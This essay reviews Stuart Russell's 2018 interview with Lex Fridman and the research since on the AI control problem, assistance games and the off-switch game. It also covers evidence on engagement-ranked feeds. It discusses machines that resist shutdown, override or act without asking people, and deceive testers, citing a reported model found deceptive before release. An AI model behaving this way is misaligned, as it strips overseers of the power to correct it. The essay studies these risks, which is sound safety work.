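# Stuart Russell on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2018): the long-term future of AI

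## The 2018 interview and its arguments from stories and comparisons

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, long the field's standard textbook. On 9 December 2018 Lex Fridman, then a research scientist at MIT, published an 86-minute interview with him. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell co-founded at Berkeley, featured the interview in a notice dated the same day, *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018). Fridman recorded the interview both for an MIT course on artificial general intelligence and as the ninth episode of his podcast. Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019.

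In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, Russell and Fridman discuss chess, Go, self-driving cars and the history of AI for more than half an hour before they turn to risk. Russell thinks a chess program threatens nobody, because chess is easier than the real world in that the player knows all the rules and sees the whole board. He says researchers make progress by giving up such simplifications one at a time, and that each one they give up multiplies what AI can do by perhaps a thousand. He worries about where that progress ends, and he argues mostly from stories and comparisons, several of them about his colleagues. He told Fridman that he had collected a long list of reasons clever AI scientists gave for not worrying, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) calls the chapter of *Human Compatible* that answers them the highlight of the book.

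### The standard model and King Midas

An objective is what a machine works to maximise or achieve, such as a score, a reward or a goal state. Russell pointed out that statisticians minimise a loss function, control theorists minimise a cost function, and operations researchers maximise a reward. In each field, the work starts only after someone outside it has supplied the function. He later called this arrangement, in which people fix the objective and the machine optimises it, the standard model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, he accepted some of the blame for it because the first three editions of his textbook present AI that way.

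Value alignment is agreement between the objective a machine pursues and what people want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or all of humanity. The term therefore doesn't specify whose values count. The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell describes this problem as the subject of his last decade of research, and he wants people to keep that power "forever".

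Russell uses the story of King Midas to illustrate what goes wrong. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and the gods, who stand in for the machine, grant exactly that. His food, his drink and his family turn to gold, and he dies of misery and starvation. In the King Midas problem, a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given, but nobody wanted the result. Russell thinks nearly every culture has a version of the story, such as the one with the genie, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

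Russell's ending is grimmer than Ovid's, in which the god relents and Midas washes the gift off in a river. Ovid's river and the genie's third wish both undo an earlier wish, and the argument about machines depends on whether people will be able to take back what they ask for.

Some eminent people worried about this early on. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned to play considerably better than Samuel did. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the theory of automatic control, saw it and concluded that we must be certain the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire, in Russell's paraphrase. Russell commented that we can't do that. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip humanity quickly. He hoped that with luck we might turn off the power at strategic moments, but thought our species would still be humbled. Russell thinks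 Turing was too hopeful, because a sufficiently intelligent machine will not let anyone switch it off.

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. People cannot, in practice, write down in advance everything they care about.
2. A capable optimiser will sacrifice whatever the written objective leaves out.
3. A machine that treats its objective as certainly correct has no reason to listen when people object.
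4. So the more capable such machines become, the worse the results get and the harder it is to correct them.

Russell told Fridman that a complete specification is possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice. He based this partly on the history of moral philosophy. For some two hundred years people have proposed formulas for good decisions, and critics have kept finding outcomes that satisfy the formula but appal everyone. Maximising the sum of everybody's utility may favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and maximising pleasure might favour hooking everyone up to a heroin drip. In the 2020 debate he said that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, since nobody is proposing to change it, yet a great many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

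A simple calculation illustrates the claim about sacrifice. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and people care about the product of the two amounts. An even split gives the maximum, 50 × 50 = 2,500. But the machine is told to maximise the farm's share, with no mention of the river. If it can divert only 10 units from the even split, the result is 60 × 40 = 2,400, and hardly anyone notices. If it can divert everything, the result is 100 × 0 = 0, though the objective is no more wrong than before. Russell made the general point to Pinker that an optimiser will typically push the unlisted variables to extreme values, because that yields more of what is on the list.

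Russell pictures the machine ignoring people who jump up and down and shout "no", because by its calculations the matter is settled. It may also gather resources or defend itself against interference, since both raise its chance of success. His remedy is a machine that is unsure what its objective is, which targets the premise that the machine won't listen and accepts the other two.

A parable can show how a person could get exactly what he asked for and be ruined by it, without any malice or malfunction. It can't show how likely that is, and people who accept the whole chain of reasoning disagree sharply about the odds. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build it with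 anything like today's methods. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI will destroy us. He expected early warnings, followed by either strong restrictions or a safe design.

Russell is less patient with people who use low odds as a reason not to think about the risk from superhuman AI. One colleague had argued that such AI might in theory destroy the world, but so might a black hole that materialised next to the Earth. Russell answered that if the whole physics community were working to materialise one, you would ask whether that was a good idea. His answer is fair because effort changes the odds, but it doesn't establish what the odds are.

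### Pinker's objection

Pinker thinks the Midas story works only if both the machine and its engineers are stupid. He argues that an optimiser that pursued a single goal whatever the side effects would be "self-evidently unintelligent", because avoiding that sort of idiocy is part of intelligence. In his view, a truly intelligent system would understand what Midas meant. He also points out that carmakers do not design for speed alone, but install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Nor, he argues, would anyone sensible give a machine control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first.

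Russell replied that Pinker had included good behaviour in his definition of "intelligent". Adding more goals does not help much. A thousand goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and there are probably another million things the designers should have included but never thought of.

Pinker himself supplied the premise for a shorter answer. Earlier in the same conversation, he endorsed David Hume's distinction between what one wants and how one gets it, and called the two logically independent. If they are, a machine could know what Midas meant and use that knowledge to pursue some other goal, as a confidence trickster uses his understanding of his victim's wishes. Somebody would have to build in the goal of serving Midas.

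So the objection about understanding fails. The one about engineers holds up better, because it is an empirical claim about how people build things. Russell doubted that tests were as reliable as Pinker assumed, since Intel checked the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still shipped a faulty circuit. An episode from autumn 2026 partly supports both men. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The tests caught the problem, as Pinker would expect, but a leading laboratory with every reason to want a well-behaved product had still built the model and scheduled its release.

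### Does the story fit a trained model?

Engineers train a language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that score well, and whatever goals it has come from that training. Nobody tells the model its objective the way Midas told the gods his wish.

The Midas parable now fits single requests badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) quotes Russell as saying that a well-made robot would have asked the king whether he was sure he wanted to include his food, drink and relatives, and suggested a magic word for objects he pointed at. A current chatbot would very likely answer in much the same way. A lecture at Gresham College (2023) used Midas to show how hard it is to specify an objective that contains all of human common sense, but language models learned a good deal of common sense from their training text without anyone specifying it.

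The comparison fits training more closely, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human judgements. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for the tricks models use to score well without doing the job. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

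The myth leaves out another way to fail. The gods gave Midas exactly what he asked for, but training may leave a model with goals that match neither what its designers wanted nor the score they wrote down. In that case, specifying the score better would not prevent the failure. Russell still tells the story the old way. In an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports in Ukrainian, he said that the standard model worked well enough in the laboratory, where a robot that can only move about the building does little harm by obeying "go to the lift", but that it breaks down when a system can act in many ways in the real world. He also said that he regrets having used the term "value alignment", which he dates to 2014, because people now imagine that the solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, a goal he calls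 unattainable.

### Gorillas, corporations and a cruise ship

Russell's other well-known comparison is the gorilla problem. He says that a few million years ago the gorillas made something more intelligent than themselves, humans, and now there is nothing they can do about it. Strictly, gorillas and humans share an ancestor. He does not find the comparison very useful on its own, because the only advice that follows from it is not to build the AI. He told Fridman that holding back would be really hard and that he was not proposing it.

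Pinker objected to comparisons of this kind in 2020. He argued that intelligence and a drive to dominate come together in humans because natural selection is a competition, and that a machine designed for some other purpose need not have both. He also argued that not every purposeful system protects itself, since a bee dies when it stings. According to the Future of Life Institute, Russell agreed that a machine need not have a drive to dominate, but denied that any serious thinker relies on that idea. His concern is that computing power and other resources help with almost any objective, a point he credits to the researcher Steve Omohundro. The gorilla comparison therefore illustrates the stakes but doesn't explain why such an outcome would occur, which the Midas story has to do.

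Corporations make a more useful comparison because the mechanism is visible. Russell told Fridman that some people say AI systems have already taken over the world and that we call them corporations. On this view, corporations are algorithmic machines that happen to use people as components and that optimise quarterly profit. In the debate with Pinker, Russell applied this to the fossil fuel industry. Pinker gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a cost that nobody pays is missing from the objective, like the river in the water example.

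Besides loss of control, Russell expects AI to go wrong through misuse and overuse. He argues that even if researchers learn to make perfectly safe systems, "Dr. Evil" will not want them. He regards misuse as partly a policing problem and partly a matter of how the profession teaches its members. Overuse would make us like guests on a cruise ship, he said, which is fine for a week. He calls this the WALL-E problem, after the animated film in which people live on a spaceship, waited on by machines, and have grown fat and stupid.

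He put a number on what is at risk. Just over 100 billion people have ever lived, and each spent about ten years learning things that keep civilisation going:

100 billion people × 10 years = 1 trillion person-years.

Ten years per person is a high estimate, because many of those people died as small children, but halving it would not weaken the argument. Until now, people have had to learn this knowledge because written instructions cannot run a sewage works on their own. Once machines can do the work, people lose the incentive to learn, and Russell thinks the resulting loss of knowledge would be almost irreversible. He recommends E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people attend lectures through screens, rarely meet, forget how anything works and become vulnerable when the machine fails.

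Russell said that a well-designed AI would recognise that people want autonomy and would decline to carry them up Everest in a helicopter. He fears that we would override it because we are short-sighted and lazy. But the solution he seeks to the control problem is supposed to let people override machines, so it would not remove the danger of overuse.

### Pills, algorithms and the law

Russell's comparison with medicine has the most direct policy implication. A surgeon with a wrong idea about an operation finds out after three or four patients, but a drug company can make and sell three or four billion pills and learn perhaps six months or a year later that people are dying of heart attacks. This, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is why the United States has a Food and Drug Administration and trials in stages. Software can also reach billions of people, since anyone can write a loop that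 runs from one to five billion. Yet no agency, he said, stood between the human race and "a bunch of undergraduates with too much caffeine". His example was the social media feed that selects for clicks. Fridman suggested that the market provided oversight, because users would abandon a product that corrupted society. Russell answered that by then the product might have broken the political system that lets capitalism function.

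The comparison between algorithms and drugs is sound about scale and delay but weaker elsewhere. A company can quickly withdraw a bad algorithm, but nobody can withdraw a pill that a patient has already swallowed. Drug trials also work because the harm falls on individual patients, whom doctors can compare with a control group. If an algorithm harms a whole political system, there is no identical country without the algorithm to serve as a control. Russell admitted in 2018 that nobody had even thought about what an algorithm would have to do to pass a stage-one trial.

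He also made a more modest proposal, that machines should have to disclose that they are machines, and it has had more success. He noted that California already had such a law, but only for fraudulent transactions and attempts to change someone's vote. That law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019 and is about as narrow as he said. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for this requirement, which has exceptions for law enforcement but is close to the general rule Russell wanted.

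Safety trials are further off, at least in the United States. Illinois has moved some way towards them. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a statute signed in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An annual audit is much weaker than a licence, which would keep a model off the market until it passed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that one of Russell's chief concerns was how much governments and regulators were struggling to keep pace.

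By September Russell was calling for AI systems to be licensed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed slowing the frontier of AI development in the way a safety car slows a Formula 1 race. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises Russell's reply in the Guardian, where he argued that this gets the order wrong. He pointed out that a new aircraft flies only after it has passed its tests and the government has issued a certificate of airworthiness, even if that takes more than a year. He agreed with part of Amodei's letter, which says that a model reaching a given level of capability should have corresponding certificates. In the October interview he again called for mandatory state certification before release. President Trump has opposed tighter regulation and dismissed the talk of catastrophe as "fake".

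Russell argues that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about 1 in 100 million a year. By his account, some company executives put it between one in ten and one in five. No trial could directly show that a system met Russell's threshold. By the usual statistical rule, it would take some 300 million trouble-free years of operation, added up over independent systems, to be 95 per cent confident that the annual risk was below 1 in 100 million. Russell had told Pinker that testing was unlikely to give much confidence about machines more powerful than people. Aircraft certificates rest partly on engineers' understanding of why the wing stays on. Certifying an AI system to Russell's threshold would need the equivalent, a theory from which safety follows. He was already asking for one in 2018, when he spoke to Fridman of "provably beneficial" machines.

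## The theory of a machine that is unsure what people want

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell said that a machine unsure of its objective will defer to people. When somebody says "don't do that", it learns that something it thought reasonable is not what people want, and it stops because it is trying to do what they want. He called this point "absolutely central" to the control problem. He and three colleagues had already worked out some of the mathematics, though he didn't present it on the podcast.

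A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that staying on helps with the coffee, but a machine may have other goals, such as respect for what people prefer, that count in favour of shutting down. He thinks anyone who predicts that a machine will resist shutdown has to say what its goals are and how much weight each has. That is a fair demand, and Russell's proposal meets it by making human preferences the machine's only goal.

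### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who share one payoff, which is how well things turn out according to the person's preferences. The person knows her own preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and revises these probabilities as it watches what she does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the three principles that Russell builds on: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

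*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a version in which the players take turns and the person moves first. Each pair of moves changes the world and produces a reward that depends on the person's hidden goal. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The person may do best by choosing a move that teaches the robot something, even if another move would advance the task just as well. To play perfectly, the robot must plan over everything it might come to believe, which takes far too much computation for most realistic problems.

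### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces all this to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

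A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the comparison is:

- Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].
- The better of acting and switching off is worth max(E[U], 0).

The first is never less than the second. max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

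Suppose the action is worth +50 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

- Acting: 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10.
- Switching off: 0.
- Waiting: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

The robot does better by leaving the decision to her, even though it thinks the action is probably good. This is true only if the use of the switch carries information about U. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 5.

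The 20 points the robot gains by waiting are the value of her information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to an older theorem, which holds that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Russell used the same principle earlier in the interview to explain how game programs choose which moves to think about. Suppose one move guarantees a draw and another looks slightly worse but might win. The program should study the second move, because more thought could change its choice, but it should not spend time on a move that is certainly terrible.

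By the same logic, the robot has no reason to ask when no answer could change what it does, or when the burden of asking outweighs the benefit of the answer. In the example, the robot would stop asking once that burden exceeded 20. The theorem assumes that asking places no burden on the person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results need this assumption.

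### When people make mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 50 − 0.4 × e × 50 = 30 − 50e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The limit on e is lower for a more confident robot. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 45 and waiting is worth 47.5 − 50e, so e must be below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should wait if and only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

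Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the general formula, which works for any beliefs and lets the error rate differ between good and bad actions. They model a mistaken person as somebody who pursues the opposite of her own interests, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic, though the arithmetic needs only the error rates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed something gentler, that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is then:

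σ² × (how strongly her approval responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were triggered at random. So a robot that is very sure of itself and doubts the person's judgment will not wait for the person to decide.

Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the uncertain robot's response to shutdown is a feature, as Milli and colleagues held in "Should Robots Be Obedient?", or a bug, as Ryan Carey held. Milli and colleagues argued that robots should not always defer to people who are behaving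 irrationally. The toddler seems an easy case, but the robot has to judge who is irrational, and a sufficiently confident one would treat people jumping up and down and shouting "no" the same way as the toddler.

### Wrong beliefs

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argued that a robot's last-resort shutdown button should work even if programmers made large errors in the robot's starting beliefs, its account of the reward or the way it classifies actions. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) People need the button most when they suspect a malfunction and the robot has already heard and rejected their advice. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify and that could override everything else, in a system with no incentive to remove or ignore it. He thought it quite feasible to build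 one within an assistance game.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) takes the point further with a version of Russell's example. Alice's digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel. It believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer may mislead the assistant, because the line is bad or because she is deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

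At an error rate of 2 per cent, a "no" would leave the assistant about 84 per cent sure that Alice dislikes the hotel, but it would book anyway, because it expects to lose only 5 if she does and to gain 45 if she doesn't. A machine that learns from people may therefore still disobey them. Neth grants that refusing to defer can be reasonable when the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because nobody had to write down the right objective, and now somebody has to write down the right starting beliefs, which is presumably just as hard. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because several of the others reduce to it.

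Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how easily the robot can go wrong. A person and a robot are stacking blocks into one of two shapes. The next block for the first shape must go at the side, while the second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person moves as if she were working alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second shape when she actually wants the first, she cannot correct it. A block on top would suggest the second shape, and a block at the side fits both, so it changes the robot's belief too little. To fix this, they have the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. She would have put the block on top if she wanted the second shape, so a block at the side shows that she wants the first. They prove that this works in a single step, but only for a restricted class of games.

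Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related difficulty, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because it has something to learn, so once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. In the worked example, a robot that is 99.9 per cent confident will wait only for a person who errs less than once in a thousand times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this in their conclusion. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

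If what people want is among the possibilities a robot considers at the start, the robot can learn it and do it, and nobody will need the switch. If it isn't, more evidence can make the robot confident in a wrong answer, and it will stop deferring to people when they most need it to.

### Private knowledge and unwelcome information

The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, dropped that assumption. In their example, a robot has some code for deleting files. The code suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the person's operating system, with equal chances. Only the robot can see which kind of code it has, and only the person knows which version she is running. The payoffs from running the code are:

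| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for her approval, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the robot instead runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So even a perfectly rational person and a robot that shares her goals can be better off when the robot sometimes acts without asking her.

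Letting the robot explain itself fixes this case. If it tells her which code it has and then waits, she approves only the two matching combinations and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person. But the best robot can defer less with limited communication than with none, and it can also defer less when the person has more information. A machine far more capable than people may be unable to pass on everything it knows in a form they can use, in which case this fix is unavailable.

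Neth's other objection is that a robot may not value learning at all. The theorem about free information holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a robot that sees any chance of updating wrongly will sometimes have reason to avoid evidence. Neth answers the suggestion that engineers should not build such cautious robots by saying that many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too.

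He concludes that the interesting proofs rest on strong assumptions and may apply only to machines that will never exist, and that little can be proved from assumptions weak enough to cover real machines. He argues that a guarantee must also cover rare cases, since one irreversible action may be enough to do lasting harm. He does not claim that uncertain robots would usually disobey.

### Rewarding deference directly

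Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference instead of trying to derive it from uncertainty. His robot has five goals in order of priority: wait for the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task well. The goals are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. In the one-step game, the robot's best policy is therefore always to wait, no matter how mistaken the person is or which of them knows more.

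This removes the dependence on the robot's beliefs about human preferences, but the robot can achieve less. In the file example, a robot that always waits and does not explain itself earns 1, when 7/4 was possible. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and argues that how much loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown in the first place. Designers must also train the five goals into a real system. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure stays small if the errors in the learned goals and in planning are small, but he acknowledges that safety then depends largely on the quality of the training data and the evaluation.

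He also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. A robot that always waits for a person who approves terrible plans is fully correctable but does harm. One that has disabled its off switch and happens to do only good is beneficial, though nobody can correct it. To get both, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant person who presses the switch whenever the expected result of going ahead is worse than that of stopping. So although his robot tolerates human error when it decides whether to wait, that error still determines whether waiting does any good.

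### More than one person

All of these models assume one person with fixed preferences. Neth points out that a proposal might change what Alice wants, and that a robot might have an incentive to give her preferences that are easier to satisfy. An off switch does not address either problem.

A robot that serves several people needs a rule for combining what they want. Suppose an action is worth +30 to each of two people and −50 to a third. The total is +10 and the majority is in favour, but the third person has good reason to switch the robot off. Even if the robot knows all three numbers exactly, it may not know whose objection should count, and it can't learn this by watching the people for longer.

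When he spoke to Fridman, Russell was reading about moral formulas such as the utilitarian rule of maximising total utility. By that rule, 2 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each are better than 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each, because the totals are 2 trillion and 1 trillion. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Russell thought the old disputes over such formulas were almost exactly parallel to current ones about AI, but he did not see the idea that one should be uncertain about the objective in many of them. He also suggested that argument between people is a way of reasoning under uncertainty, since it assumes that either side could be wrong. Uncertainty over rival formulas would at least stop a machine from pushing one of them to its extreme. The machine would still need a way to decide how much weight to give each formula, and no observation of human behaviour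 settles that.

Even one person's preferences can pose difficulties. Benavoli and colleagues consider somebody who cannot rank two options because they are good in different ways. Companies that train language models on human judgements usually make people pick one of two answers. Someone who cannot rank them may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like error to a robot. If the robot in the worked example assumed she errs half the time, it would value waiting at 5 and acting at 10, so it would stop consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues argue that machines must allow for incomplete preferences, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal.

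Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further and denies that a human utility function exists. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, U in the off-switch game refers to nothing, and a robot that updates its beliefs about U is estimating a fixed quantity that doesn't exist. A robot could keep several objectives separate, but it would still have to choose among them when it acts. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision. Booking a hotel is a task of that kind, and a single number may describe what the user wants well enough. A single number is least plausible for the future of humanity, which is what Russell wants machines to defer to us about.

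### Provably beneficial machines

Russell told Fridman that vague assurances of benefit were not enough, because a superintelligent machine would find loopholes in them, as tax evaders do in a badly written law. He therefore aimed for "provably beneficial" machines. But he also said that a proof shows only that one theoretical entity benefits another, and that the framework "may not match the real world in some crucial way". He expected a long process of revising it. Most of the work described here is part of that process, including the paper on private knowledge that he co-wrote.

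In October 2026, Russell expressed regret over the term "value alignment", which does not fit the theory well. A robot that believed it was perfectly aligned would learn nothing from a human's attempt to switch it off, and the slightest doubt about human judgement would make it act on its own. In November, he again proposed machines that are uncertain of their goals.

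## Experiments and observations on systems built since

Some of Russell's claims to Fridman are about existing machines, so researchers can check them. The most specific of these was about social media.

### Do feeds make people predictable?

Engagement ranking orders posts or adverts by how likely a user is to click on or respond to them. Russell said on the podcast that this works differently from matching people's preferences, though it sounds similar. A company earns more when it can predict clicks better, so the way to maximise clicks is "to modify the people to make them more predictable". He said the feed does this by pushing each person to the nearest extreme. He thought there was a reasonable argument that this was helping to destroy democracy.

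An invented example shows how a feed could gain clicks by changing a user's tastes. The feed shows a man 1,000 posts a week, and because his tastes vary, he clicks on 500. A week of angry politics would get only 300 clicks, but afterwards he would click on 900 of every 1,000 posts. The feed would lose 200 clicks that week and then gain 400 a week. Only a system that counts clicks in later weeks, rather than picking each post for its chance of an immediate click, would make that trade on purpose.

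Russell's argument holds only if ranking promotes divisive posts, those posts change people, and the system shows them because changed people click more. The evidence is good for the first claim, mixed for the second and mostly missing for the third.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of them in mixed order. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the recent ones, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case, and angrier by 0.47. Users also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

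Users slightly preferred ranked tweets to chronological ones overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the site longer. This is a small King Midas problem, since the company got the engagement it asked for by showing people political tweets they said they didn't want.

Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious fix, which is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, paid for the study.

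In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X (formerly Twitter) drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking system may therefore promote hostile posts because they are political rather than because they are hostile.

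Their main experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, tested whether such posts change people. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some users and added them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

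Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with three or more years of the national trend in hostility between the parties. These are large shifts for one week, but the margins of error nearly reach zero and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. The reordering had no significant effect on how long people stayed, how much they reposted or how many posts they liked. A platform could perhaps show less of this material without losing much business, which would count against the idea that it has to inflame people to make money.

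That experiment changed the mix of posts. It did not compare X's own ranking with no ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became:

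- 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Switching the ranking off made no significant difference to the political views of people who had been using it. The ranking had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains much of the result. It would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which switched off those platforms' ranking for people already using it, found no political effect.

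On this evidence, Russell was right that a feed can change people in a way that outlasts it, but less right about the direction. Republicans and independents became more conservative on particular issues, Democrats hardly changed, and hostility between the parties did not grow. If feeds drove everyone to the nearest extreme, the left should also have moved further left. The results depend on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed. Only a quarter of users had done so, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

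Evidence from YouTube supports Russell even less. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of the YouTube interface. The researchers manipulated the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe, and detected no polarising effect from more partisan recommendations. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The results cast doubt on claims of sudden conversion, but they can't rule out slow change over years.

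None of this establishes why a ranking system shows what it shows. The experiments on Twitter and X measured what people saw, felt and did, but not whether their clicks became easier to predict. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted whether a user would engage with a particular tweet in any of ten ways. That resembles the feed in the example that would not give up 200 clicks. Even so, companies test versions of their ranking against each other and keep those that bring users back, so a version that happens to change people profitably could win without anybody having planned it.

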